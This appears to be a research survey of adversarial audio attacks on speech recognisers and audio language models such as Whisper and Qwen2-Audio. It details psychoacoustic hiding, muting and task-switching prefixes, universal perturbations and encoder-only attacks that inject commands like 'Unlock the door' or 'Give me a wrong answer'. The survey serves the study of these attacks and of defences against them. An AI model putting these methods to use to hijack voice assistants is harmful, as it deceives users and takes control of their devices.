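| 850 Hz | 1 Bark below | 25 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 52 dB |
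| 1,170 Hz | 1 Bark above | 32 dB |
| 1,350 Hz | 2 Barks above | 12 dB |
| 1,570 Hz | 3 Barks above | nothing |

At the tone's own frequency, the second sound can have 38% of the tone's amplitude and go unheard, but a few hundred hertz away the tone doesn't mask it at all. Masking extends further above the tone's frequency than below it, and further above for louder tones. At frequencies above an 80 dB tone, the masking threshold falls by only 12 dB per Bark, compared with 20 dB for the 60 dB tone.

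### Hiding a perturbation under speech

Qin and colleagues compute a threshold for every frequency in every short stretch of the recording. They use windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, that start every 32 milliseconds. In each window, they look for maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that exceed the threshold in quiet and are the strongest component within half a Bark. Noise-like maskers hide more than pure tones do, but Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone to be on the safe side. They then add up the contributions of all the maskers and the threshold in quiet, converting from decibels to power and back:

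$$\theta(k) = 10\log_{10}\Big[10^{\mathrm{ATH}(k)/10} + \sum_j 10^{T_j(k)/10}\Big]$$

A sound file does not fix the playback volume, so they assume that its strongest component reaches 96 dB.

The attack then penalises only the part of the perturbation that rises above the threshold:

$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{\lfloor N/2\rfloor + 1}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\max\big\{p_\delta(k) - \theta(k),\,0\big\}$$

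Here N is the window length and p_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k. In the example above, a 30 dB perturbation at 1,170 Hz adds no penalty, but a 40 dB one does because it exceeds the threshold by 8 dB. The full objective is the recogniser's loss on the target sentence plus α times this penalty.

Qin and colleagues found this objective hard to minimise from the start, because it is difficult to push a large perturbation under the threshold while also fooling the recogniser, so they split the search into two stages. For the first 1,000 steps, they ignore masking and look for a small perturbation that produces the target, much as Carlini and Wagner did. For the next 4,000 steps, they remove the cap on the perturbation's peak and add the penalty, so the perturbation can grow louder where the speech masks it. They raise α by a fifth if a check shows that the transcript matches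 the target, and otherwise lower it by a fifth.

They attacked Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser from Google, with 1,000 audiobook clips and target sentences about as long as the originals. Lingvo produced the exact target every time, though it had transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake. The penalty makes audible changes less likely but doesn't rule them out, so some successful perturbations may have exceeded the threshold.

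### The price of staying under the threshold

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, had already used masking against Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with older statistical methods. They took their thresholds from MP3 compression. They scaled the gradient at each frequency and moment by the room left under the threshold, instead of adding a penalty, so the search made no further changes where none was left. They also chose the alignment of the target sentence that best fit the original sound, which reduced the changes needed.

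The hearing thresholds were very tight, so Schönherr and colleagues let the perturbation exceed them by a set amount. The table gives their results after 500 steps. WER is measured against the attacker's target sentence, so a lower WER means a more successful attack. The last two columns show how far the perturbation exceeded the thresholds on average.

| Allowance | WER, speech | Audible excess, speech | Audible excess, music |
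|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2% | 10.1 dB | 4.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB | 3.6 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB | 3.4 dB |
| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB | 2.0 dB |

With no allowance, the attack on speech usually did not succeed within 500 steps. In a separate test with up to 5,000 steps and varied target sentences, at most 9 of 100 attempts failed at each of the three allowances. An allowance of 40 dB is hardly a constraint, since it permits a hundred times the amplitude of the threshold. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, a 2025 paper on systems that clean up noisy speech, still tests values from 0 to 40 dB.

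SNR does not track these differences well. Among successful examples, SNR was 21.8 dB with an allowance of 20 dB and 19.4 dB with no allowance, even though the stricter setting left less audible excess.

Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to transcribe original and altered clips over headphones in a soundproofed room. The listeners got 12.59% of words wrong on the originals and 12.61% on the altered clips. None of them understood the hidden sentence, even when they heard the perturbation by itself. The attack left the speech intelligible and kept the message secret, but listeners may still have heard the added noise, since people can transcribe a hissing recording accurately.

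In a second test, thirty people rated the sound quality of versions of nine clips from 0 to 100. Schönherr and colleagues excluded three listeners who failed to rate the reference clips reliably. The unmasked attacks got the lowest ratings and the masked ones did significantly better, but listeners still usually preferred the original. The exception was a recording of twittering birds, for which many listeners rated the masked versions about as highly as the original.

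"Unnoticeable" sometimes means only that listeners can't make out the hidden message, even if they hear noise. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) played each of six examples to 25 people and asked them to pick the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For five of the examples, only one or two people chose correctly, while guessing would give about three correct answers. Yakura and Sakuma concluded that the examples sound like "mere noise" and are almost unnoticeable. However, Qin and colleagues point out that one of these perturbations was louder than the original recording.

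### What Qin's listeners heard

Qin and colleagues tested whether people could hear the perturbation. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and removed three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each person did one of three 20-question tasks and could replay the clips as often as they liked. The clips came from 100 recordings. Each recording had two adversarial versions with the same target sentence, one masked and one made with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

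| Task | Unaltered audio | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picks the original as the more natural of two clips | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Judges a clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Masking clearly helped. When listeners compared the two attacks directly, they chose the masked version as the more natural one 83% of the time.

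The single-clip task gives the most favourable result. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, and Qin and colleagues consider this task the closest to a real attack, where nobody has the original to compare. But the answers depend on what a listener counts as noise. In a later round, which included louder attacks designed to survive room echoes, listeners heard noise in only 6% of the clean clips. Qin and colleagues attribute the drop to the contrast with the obviously noisy ones. (Even with masking, the room-proof attacks sounded noisy 83% of the time.)

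The paired task removes much of this problem because listeners only have to say which clip sounds more natural. Suppose that a listener either hears the difference and picks the original, or hears no difference and guesses. To pick the original in 66% of pairs, listeners must then have heard the difference in 32% and guessed correctly in half of the remaining 68%. By the same calculation, they heard the difference in 64% of pairs for Carlini and Wagner's attack. This model is crude, but it suggests that masking halved the share of audible perturbations.

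The third task gave a similar result. Listeners called 24% of the masked pairs different, but also 15% of the identical pairs, so only the gap of 9 percentage points is evidence that they heard the perturbation. They improved by about 3% from the first half of the session to the second, which suggests that people can learn what to listen for.

These figures show that the perturbation can be heard, so "imperceptible" can mean only that someone who hears a clip without the original will probably not suspect it. The percentages are averages over many people and recordings, so some clips may have been obvious to nearly everyone, and some listeners may have heard most of the changes. Qin and colleagues collected no information on age or gender, so nobody can tell how well their listeners represent the public.

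### Later tests on speech

Later researchers got less favourable results from the same approach. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports a test in which 25 people said whether clips were clean. They called 82% of the originals clean, close to the 81% in Qin's study. But they called only 36% of the masked examples clean, compared with 77% in Qin's study, and 14% of the unmasked ones. Masking again made the perturbations harder to hear, but most remained audible.

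The listeners may explain part of the difference. Nearly three-quarters of them were between 21 and 30, an age at which hearing is usually good, and most sat in quiet surroundings. The attack itself may also have been louder, since these listeners noticed even the unmasked version more often than Qin's listeners did. Either way, a masking penalty in the code is not evidence that people can't hear the result. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) still adds such a penalty to its loss.

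Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked programs that remove background noise from speech, and made three of them turn clear speech into gibberish. In response to the earlier listening tests, they lowered every threshold by 12 dB, to a quarter of the amplitude. They also accounted for the way a loud sound can mask quieter ones just before and after it. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then heard 12 pairs of original and altered inputs in an ABX test, in which the listener says which of two clips matches a third.

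The listeners were right 59% of the time, against 50% for chance. The difference was not statistically significant, but Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that a less cautious test might have found it so. Results varied widely between listeners and between clips, and there were too few of both to show that the perturbations were inaudible. Still, the trained listeners' poor performance is encouraging for the attacker. The attack also had an easier goal than Qin's, because it only had to make the output unintelligible. *Houdini*, which also aimed only to cause errors, had come even closer to chance, at 53.73%, without any masking.

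### Music

A full band or orchestra has energy across much of the spectrum, so it can mask a perturbation at many frequencies. A solo flute has its energy in a few narrow peaks, and between them there may be little to mask an added sound. In a quiet passage or a pause, a perturbation is inaudible only if it falls below the threshold in quiet. In *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021) chose recordings of single instruments and voices partly because perturbations are easier to notice in them. They call their perturbations "almost imperceptible", but they base this on SNR and their own listening examples, not on a test with listeners. One of their attacks uses a multi-scale spectral loss, which compares spectrograms made with several window lengths, to keep the altered sound close to the original.

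Dense music can hide a perturbation better than speech can. In Schönherr's experiments, the audible excess was smaller for music at every setting, and about half as large when the attack ignored the hearing thresholds. But Carlini and Wagner needed a louder perturbation for music than for speech. The two studies used different recognisers and recordings, but their results are compatible, because music can require a louder perturbation and still hide it better.

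Listeners notice standard attacks on music classifiers. In *MAIA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to rate altered songs from 1 (highly noticeable change) to 5 (no perceivable difference). They attacked a genre classifier and a system that recognises cover songs. PGD scored 3.1 to 3.2, and an attack of Carlini and Wagner's type scored 3.3 to 3.4. Their own white-box method, which uses a music generator to rewrite the passages that most influence the classifier, scored 3.8 to 4.0. The published results include no ratings for pairs of identical clips, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap to 5 reflects audible changes and how much reflects cautious listeners.

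The figures for singing were close to Qin's for speech. In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) played 300 altered clips of synthetic singing to 20 people with a background in music, half through loudspeakers and half through headphones. The listeners judged 85.25% free of suspicious noise when they heard the altered clips alone, and 74.75% indistinguishable from the original when they heard both. The originals were also synthetic, so they may have had flaws that helped hide the changes.

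### Can software predict what listeners will notice?

Listening tests are slow, so researchers usually rely on a formula such as SNR. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, tested how well such formulas match listeners' judgments. They altered ten-second clips from 1,000 tracks in six ways, producing 18,000 pairs of original and altered audio. The paper also mentions 3,000 reference clips, which would fit three clips per track. Two hundred volunteers, 50 of them with a musical background, rated how similar each pair sounded. They also heard two altered versions of the same clip and chose the one closer to the original.

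Liu, Sang and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a formula puts the clips in the same order as the listeners and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Against the choices between altered versions, the results were:

| Measure of similarity | Rank correlation with listeners |
|---|---|
| SNR | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q, a model of human hearing | 0.31 |
| Best existing measure, based on features from the music model MERT | 0.44 |
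| MERT with a simple trained addition | 0.55 |
| The new perceptual model | 0.65 |

The new model starts from MERT, a neural network that other researchers had trained on a large amount of music. Liu, Sang and colleagues leave MERT unchanged and add a smaller network that turns its output into a list of 128 numbers for each moment of the clip. They train this smaller network to produce similar numbers for an original and its altered version, and different numbers for different clips. The smaller network also receives a description of the alteration, such as its type and strength. The listeners' judgments help decide when training stops, but they are not part of the training loss.

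A correlation of 0.65 is a clear improvement, though it still leaves many clips in the wrong order. A bigger problem is that none of the alterations came from an attack that follows a model's gradient. They were random noise, noise in a single frequency band, changes of pitch and speed, and compression of the volume range. Some were large, with pitch shifts of up to five semitones. This mixture puts SNR at a disadvantage, because a clip that plays slightly faster soon falls out of step with the original and has a very low SNR even if it sounds much the same. SNR may match listeners' judgments better when the only change is added noise, as in most adversarial attacks.

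It is also unclear how to use the model on a real attack. A pitch shift has a size in semitones, and band noise has a frequency and a strength, but a perturbation found by gradient search has no such description to feed into the network. Until someone tests the model against listeners on these perturbations, its score cannot replace a listening test.

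## Are today's large speech models still vulnerable?

DeepSpeech is obsolete, so attacks on it are weak evidence about the recognisers people use now. Newer systems were trained on far more speech. OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of varied recordings, and it handles background noise and unfamiliar recordings much better than earlier systems did. Researchers have found that this robustness brings very little protection against adversarial examples.

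### Whisper in 2022

Olivier and Raj attacked nine versions of Whisper in 2022, soon after its release, ranging from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters. Four handle only English and five are multilingual. To make Whisper output a chosen sentence, they adapted Carlini and Wagner's search. Whisper doesn't use CTC, so they replaced the CTC loss with the cross-entropy of each token in the target sentence.

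At first this worked badly, because the first token was unusually hard to change. They therefore gave it extra weight in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M+\lambda}\Big[(1+\lambda)\,\ell_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{M}\ell_i\Big]$$

Here M is the number of tokens in the target and ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy of token i. Olivier and Raj set λ to 1, so the first token counts twice as much as any other. In a ten-token sentence, this raises its share of the total from 10% to 18%. They don't explain why the first token is so hard to force. Later tokens are probably easier because the decoder has learned which words tend to follow each other. After "OK", the word "Google" is plausible almost regardless of the sound, but no earlier word makes "OK" plausible.

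The table gives their results on audiobook clips. The target was always "OK Google, browse to evil.com". SpeechBrain is a recogniser of similar design trained only on audiobooks, and ".en" marks the English-only versions of Whisper.

| Model | WER, clean speech | WER, white noise at 0 dB SNR | WER, PGD at 35 dB SNR | Exact target | Mean SNR, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% | 17 of 17 | 37.0 dB |
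| tiny.en | 3.4% | 89.6% | 99.0% | 16 of 17 | 41.3 dB |
| base.en | 3.0% | 64.7% | 92.8% | 17 of 17 | 38.7 dB |
| small.en | 1.9% | 46.1% | 67.2% | 14 of 17 | 40.0 dB |
| medium.en | 1.7% | 40.3% | 52.9% | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB |
| tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 90.3% | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
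| large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

An adversarial perturbation at 35 dB caused more transcription errors in every version of Whisper than white noise at 0 dB, which has as much energy as the speech itself and about 3,000 times more than the perturbation. The medium model, for example, got 36.5% of words wrong with the noise and 49.5% with the attack.

SpeechBrain and the small multilingual Whisper make the most useful comparison because they are similar in size and in accuracy on clean speech. White noise raised SpeechBrain's error rate to 89% but Whisper's to only 52%. PGD raised both to about 75%. Whisper's enormous training set had made it more robust than SpeechBrain to random noise, but not to adversarial noise.

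These untargeted results come from 75 clips. The targeted ones come from 17, so a single clip changes the success rate by 6 percentage points. The lowest result, 9 of 17 or 53%, is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 75%. Olivier and Raj state that they count an attack as successful only if its SNR is above 30 dB. But the average SNRs for the medium and large models are 29.5 and 26.6 dB, so some of the successful attacks on these two models must have been louder than that limit allows.

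The loudness figures show a clearer pattern than the success rates. At each of the four sizes that come in both versions, attacking the multilingual model took a perturbation 4 to 11 dB louder than attacking the English-only one. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may help against targeted attacks. If so, it doesn't help much, since a perturbation at 26.6 dB still has less than 5% of the speech's amplitude.

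Multilingual training also makes Whisper vulnerable at the step where it identifies the language. This step is ordinary classification, and an attacker can force a wrong label far more easily than a chosen sentence. With 30 steps of PGD at 45 dB SNR, Olivier and Raj made the medium model mistake the language of a recording for English, Tagalog or Serbian. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data, the transcripts became a mostly nonsensical mix of the true and false languages, with a WER above 100%. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, the WER could reach 75% or more. The attack did less damage to transcripts in common languages such as Italian. A product that sets the language in advance should be much less exposed to this attack.

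All of this requires the model's parameters, which OpenAI has published. It also takes time, about 25 minutes per clip for a chosen sentence on the medium model. That is no obstacle for someone who uploads a prepared file, but it rules out attacks on live speech. (Olivier and Raj also tried randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise before transcription, with mixed results.)

They did find one attack that needs no computation for each new recording. They trained a single 30-second perturbation on 70 sentences to make Whisper identify any language as Serbian. At almost 40 dB SNR, it raised the WER by 20 to 40 percentage points in every language they tested.

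### One perturbation for many recordings

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues had already made such a perturbation for DeepSpeech in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), aiming to garble the transcript of almost any recording. To measure the damage, they counted the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one transcript into the other, then divided by the length of the original. They considered an attack successful only if the result was above 0.5, so a misspelled word or two was not enough.

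Their algorithm goes through 5,000 training clips one at a time and gradually builds up the perturbation v. If v already garbles the current clip, the algorithm moves on. If not, it looks for a small addition r that will, by minimising

$$c\lVert r\rVert^2 - \text{CTC-Loss}\big(x_i+v+r,\; C(x_i)\big)$$

where C(xᵢ) is DeepSpeech's transcript of the unaltered clip. The first term keeps the addition small, and the second pushes the output away from the original transcript. The algorithm then adds r to v and clips the result to the allowed amplitude. A change that garbles one clip can undo the effect on another, so it keeps cycling through the clips until v works on a large enough share of a separate set.

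The perturbation lasts about nine seconds, and Neekhara and colleagues cut it to the length of each clip. When its peak was about 32 dB below the recording's, or 2.4% of the recording's peak amplitude, it garbled 89% of clips it had not been trained on. At 42 dB below, or 0.8%, it still garbled 56%. Random noise with the same peak had far less effect. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were about as loud as the louder version, averaging 31 dB below the recording, and made the system transcribe a chosen sentence, but each worked on only one recording.

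This perturbation covers the whole utterance, so an attacker would have to keep playing it while the person talks. Researchers later found that a fraction of a second of adversarial audio played before the speech begins can be enough to attack Whisper.

### A short sound before the speech

Whisper's decoder stops writing when it outputs a special end-of-text token. This token marks the end of a transcript and has no pronunciation. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a sound that would make Whisper output it immediately. They searched for the segment a that maximises

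$$\prod_{j} P\big(y_1=\text{end}\mid a\oplus x^{(j)}\big)$$

where a ⊕ x⁽ʲ⁾ means the segment followed by training clip j, and y₁ is the first token of the transcript. They kept the segment to 0.64 seconds and its amplitude to 0.02, on a scale where 1 is the loudest value a sound file can hold.

They trained a separate segment for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium. These segments made the models output no text for 97.8% to 99.7% of about 2,900 new audiobook clips. Random segments of the same length had no effect. The attack also worked on recordings quite unlike the audiobooks used to train it, including TED talks and BBC television, where the models output no text for at least 92% of clips.

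The attack failed mostly on long recordings. With the medium model, the clips it failed on averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the others, and Whisper still transcribed only 25 of the 43. To find out why, Raina and colleagues measured how strongly the first token's probability responded to small changes in each part of the audio. When the attack on the medium model succeeded, the gradient was 3,371 for the adversarial segment and 143 for the speech. When it failed, the gradients were 314 and 803. A successful segment therefore almost completely determines the first token.

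Raina and colleagues describe the segment as an acoustic version of the end-of-text token. This description fits transcription well but translation less well. A sound equivalent to the token should end the text whatever the task. When Whisper translated, the same segments still silenced the tiny model on at least 94% of clips in four languages, but for the medium model the rate fell to 51% for German and 11% for French.

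They also call the segment imperceptible because it is short and quiet. But it comes before the speech, so there is little to mask it, and they expect it to sound like static. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) tried to make it less noticeable. In tests on two small English-only models, the amplitude limit could be reduced from 0.02 to about 0.005 and the length from 0.64 to about 0.4 seconds before the attack lost most of its effectiveness.

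Wong and Shen then relaxed the goal by rewarding the end-of-text token at any of the first few positions instead of requiring it at the very start, so that Whisper might write a few words and then stop. They argue that this allows even quieter and shorter segments, but their results are mixed. On average, the relaxed attack left 2 words per clip for the tiny model, compared with 22 for the strict one, but 69 words for the small model, compared with 7. They say that the training for the small model had not converged, and most of their results come from a single run, so it is too early to say that the relaxed goal is better. Neither attack worked on a model other than the one it was made for.

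Whisper also has a special token that selects the task. The operator uses it to choose between transcription in the original language and translation into English. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) overrode this choice with sound alone. They ran Whisper medium in transcription mode on French speech and trained a segment to make it write the translation that it would have produced in translation mode. They tried three strengths:

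| Amplitude limit | Length | Output in English |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.64 s | 42.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 s | 62.4% |
| 2.0 | 5.12 s | 98.2% |

The quiet segment worked less than half the time. The strongest one is hard to take seriously as a hidden attack, since it lasts five seconds and its amplitude limit is twice the largest value that an ordinary sound file can hold. For almost every clip, Whisper's output was either entirely in English or entirely in French. A stronger segment switched more clips to English but did not produce mixtures. With the strongest segment, the French clips were translated about as well as in real translation mode. The results for German, Russian and Korean were worse, partly because Whisper added words that nobody had said. In 167 of the Russian clips, the translation began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one clip without the attack.

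### Prefixes for other recognisers

Muting and task switching exploit Whisper's special tokens. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu and colleagues extended the method to 13 models from four families. Six are versions of Whisper, including the large ones that the muting study left out. Three are versions of Wav2Vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser trained mostly on untranscribed speech. The other four belong to Omnilingual ASR, a multilingual system from Meta, and two of them use CTC.

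For each model and goal, they trained one prefix on audiobook clips and tested it on others:

| Goal | Models | Length of prefix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a phrase before the real transcript | 13 | 1 to 1.5 s | 97.6% success |
| Replace the whole transcript | 8 | 1.75 to 3 s | 93.4% success |
| Garble the transcript | 8 | 0.5 to 1 s | 118% WER |

(The individual success rates for replacing the transcript actually average 94.4%, so the published figure may contain a slip.)

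For the first goal, the prefix has to make the recogniser write "Give me a wrong answer" and then transcribe the speaker as usual. The loss therefore covers both the inserted phrase and the model's normal transcript. The attack worked on every type of model, but on Whisper 10% to 21% of the remaining words differed from the normal transcript, compared with 1% to 4% on the CTC models. This fits how Whisper's decoder uses the words it has already written to predict the next one.

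Replacing the whole transcript is harder, because the recogniser must also leave out everything the speaker says. The prefix does this by making the decoder output the target sentence, followed by the end-of-text token used in the muting attack. Liu and colleagues tested this only on the eight models whose decoders output one token at a time. The lowest success rate was 84%, on Whisper large-v3. A CTC recogniser has no end-of-text token and would normally go on to transcribe the speech after the prefix.

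To garble the transcript, they first tried to lower the probability of the correct words. This barely affected the largest Whisper models. Large-v3 got only 16% of words wrong, and its faster "turbo" version got 8% wrong. They then ignored the words and trained the prefix to push the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal values:

$$\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert h(a\oplus x)-h(x)\rVert^2$$

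where h is the encoder. The WER rose to 103% and 101%. On all six versions of Whisper it ended up close to 100%, which is also the score of an empty transcript. The average of 118% comes from the two Omnilingual models, which reached 151% and 181% and so must have added many words.

Liu and colleagues also played the prefixes through a loudspeaker 10 to 20 cm from the recording laptop. Inserting a phrase succeeded 91.5% of the time on three models, and replacing the transcript succeeded 89.5% of the time on two. For these tests, they shaped the prefixes to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. Twenty listeners who did not know about the attack rated how natural the sounds were on a scale of 1 to 5. Real everyday sounds averaged 4.1 and the prefixes between 2.4 and 2.9, so people could tell that something was odd, though they might still ignore a strange beep in a noisy room.

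Inserting a few words into a transcript can change a voice assistant's answer. In one demonstration, a user asked an open-source assistant for the capital of the United States while a loudspeaker played a prefix. The assistant's recogniser transcribed "Give me a wrong answer" before the question, and the assistant replied that the capital was Albuquerque, New Mexico. Zoom's transcript of the same conversation did not include the inserted phrase. This shows only that the prefix did not work on Zoom's recogniser, though Liu and colleagues take it as confirmation that people would not notice the prefix. They had made the prefix with full access to the assistant's recogniser, a version of Whisper, and they leave attacks on closed systems to future work.

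### Guessing what the speaker will say

A universal sound is the same whatever the speaker says, so it can't exploit the weak points of a particular sentence. An attack made for one sentence can, but it usually isn't ready in time. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tried to solve this by predicting the sentence. Their attack, Semantic Gambit, transcribes one to four seconds of speech, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts the next words. A small neural network then uses the audio, transcript and prediction to produce a three-second perturbation to play over the speech that follows.

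They used Wav2Vec 2.0's gradients to train this network to raise the model's CTC loss. At its most effective, the attack raised the WER from 2.05% to 35.63% at 20 dB SNR, while white noise of the same energy had almost no effect. The attack changes only three seconds of the recording, but the WER is measured over all of it, so the WER within those seconds was higher. However, a perturbation at 20 dB has 10% of the speech's amplitude, which makes it much louder than those in Olivier and Raj's tests.

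The 35.63% also assumes that the perturbation starts the moment the listening stops. In practice, the attack needs about 0.6 seconds to produce it. Xie and colleagues tested delays of half a second and one second as well. They also compared attacks that had different information about the speech. The table shows the average WER over the four listening times:

| What the attack knows | No delay | Delay of 0.5 or 1 s |
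|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one universal perturbation) | 13.8% | 13.1% |
| The sound so far | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| The sound so far and the predicted words | 27.9% | 18.1% |
| The sound so far and a transcript of the coming words | 17.9% | 17.1% |

With a realistic delay, the language model's contribution shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5, and even that may be partly chance. After one second of listening, the attack that uses only sound reached 15%, 20% and 15% at the three delays, although waiting gives it no new information. Because results vary this much, a gap of 2.5 points is weak evidence that the language model helps.

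In the last row, the network received Wav2Vec 2.0's own transcript of the coming words instead of a guess. With no delay, this attack was much weaker than the version with guesses. That result fits the idea that prediction helps even less well, because the real transcript should have produced the strongest attack if knowing the words were what mattered. Xie and colleagues conclude that having some text helps even when it doesn't match what the speaker says. It is unclear why, so although the attack was designed to predict the coming words, prediction may not be why it works.

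The paper also claims that Semantic Gambit outperforms PGD, even though PGD had the full recording and the correct transcript. With no delay, PGD raised the WER to between 12% and 17%. An attack with complete information should be able to do at least as well as one that has to guess, so the PGD search was probably too weak to show the most an attack could achieve.

How well the attack works depends heavily on the model. The same perturbations, when played to Whisper-small, left its word error rate (WER) within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%.

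### Changing the features instead of the waveform

Perturbations made for one recogniser typically fail on another, as Semantic Gambit did on Whisper. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspect that this happens because the perturbation is added directly to the waveform, where it can exploit quirks of a single model. They instead add it to a more abstract description of the speech.

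Their attack first passes the recording through WavLM, a network that turns speech into a list of features for each short frame. It adds the perturbation to these features, and a vocoder, a network that generates sound from features, turns the result back into audio:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(E(x)+\delta\big)$$

Here E is WavLM, V is the vocoder, and δ is a change to the features, not a sound. The size of δ can be at most 10% of the size of the features. The vocoder generates the whole recording anew, so subtracting a quiet noise can't recover the original, and SNR is not a useful measure of the change.

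Both networks are differentiable, so the attacker can backpropagate from a recogniser's loss to δ. Liao and colleagues computed this loss only with Whisper-small. The search lowers the probability of the correct transcript while penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring frames and extra energy above 6,000 Hz, which can make generated speech sound artificial. It takes 50 steps, or about ten seconds per clip.

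On Whisper-small itself, the attack raised the WER from 4.75% to 75.43%. The best conventional attack tested reached 79%, and the muting prefix over 99%. The new attack's advantage was on models that were not used in the search. The same audio caused a WER of 53% on Whisper-large, 42% on Wav2Vec 2.0 and 40% on HuBERT. The last two are CTC recognisers, and most of the conventional attacks did little damage to them.

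The vocoder alone might have caused these errors by distorting the speech. To check, Liao and colleagues ran the process without the part of the loss that attacks the transcript, and the WER was only 6.6%. A small group of ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with a WER of 5.47%, far lower than the machines' WER. They heard no difference between the original and the altered clip in 86% of pairs, and no noticeable distortion in 92% of the altered clips they heard alone.

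This attack needs much less access than the prefixes do, since one public model is enough to damage the transcripts of several others. However, the attacker doesn't control which wrong words the other recognisers produce.

### Language models that take audio

Many newer assistants pass the output of an audio encoder to a large language model, along with the user's text, instead of using a separate recogniser. Companies often keep the language model secret but build on a public encoder. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) asked whether access to the encoder alone is enough to control the output.

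They attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses the encoder of Whisper large-v3. They first had a speech synthesiser say the target sentence and recorded the encoder's output. Then they trained one universal perturbation to make the encoder produce the same output for any recording. Their loss compares the two sequences frame by frame:

$$1-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\cos\theta_t$$

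Here L is the number of frames, and θₜ is the angle between the encoder's output for frame t of the altered recording and its output for the same frame of the synthetic sentence. The loss is zero when the two outputs point in the same direction in every frame. The language model receives only the encoder's output from the recording, so if the match is close enough, the model should behave as if someone had spoken the target sentence.

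Ziv and colleagues trained a perturbation for each of three sentences: "Hey Qwen", "Unlock the door" and "I will delete your data". They limited each perturbation's amplitude to 0.02 and tested it on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections, which included telephone-style speech in several accents and one-second recordings of single words. The model wrote exactly the target sentence in an average of 72.8% to 92.6% of cases, depending on the sentence.

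In 2019, a similar universal perturbation could only garble DeepSpeech's output, so making a much larger model produce a chosen sentence is a considerable advance. The attack never used the language model's gradients, but it did need the exact encoder, and Ziv and colleagues tested only one system. If a company retrains a public encoder for its own product, the vectors change and the attack might fail.

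Some of these models also answer questions about video. *SoundBreak* (2026) altered only the sound in its attacks on a model that combines text, images and sound. The model answered 95.6% of questions correctly when the clips were unaltered, but 3.9% under an attack that combined several objectives.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, assumed the attacker had no access to the target. Many audio language models first use a speech tokenizer, which converts each stretch of sound into features or one of a fixed set of codes. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that different tokenizers must represent speech in similar ways, so a change that disrupts several of them should disrupt others too. Their stand-ins for the target were a tokenizer, HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and plain MFCCs. For each recording, they ran 500 steps to make the altered sound's features as different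 as possible from the original's, while penalizing any change above the masking threshold.

The direction of the change matters far more than its energy. On HuBERT, the perturbation caused a WER of 193%, while random noise with the same energy caused 10% and the same perturbation shifted in time caused 14%. In HuBERT's first layer, the features of the original and altered speech were still similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.88, but by the last layer the similarity had fallen to 0.08. The network therefore amplifies a small difference as it processes the sound. The perturbation changed the features much less in Whisper's encoder, where the cosine similarity in the last layer was 0.85.

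Zhang and colleagues also looked for a direction common to the four stand-ins by combining their gradients and keeping only the strongest shared component. In a test on 30 recordings, this component alone caused a WER of 155% on HuBERT, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the attack with the component removed. This supports their explanation for why the attack transfers, although HuBERT was one of the stand-ins.

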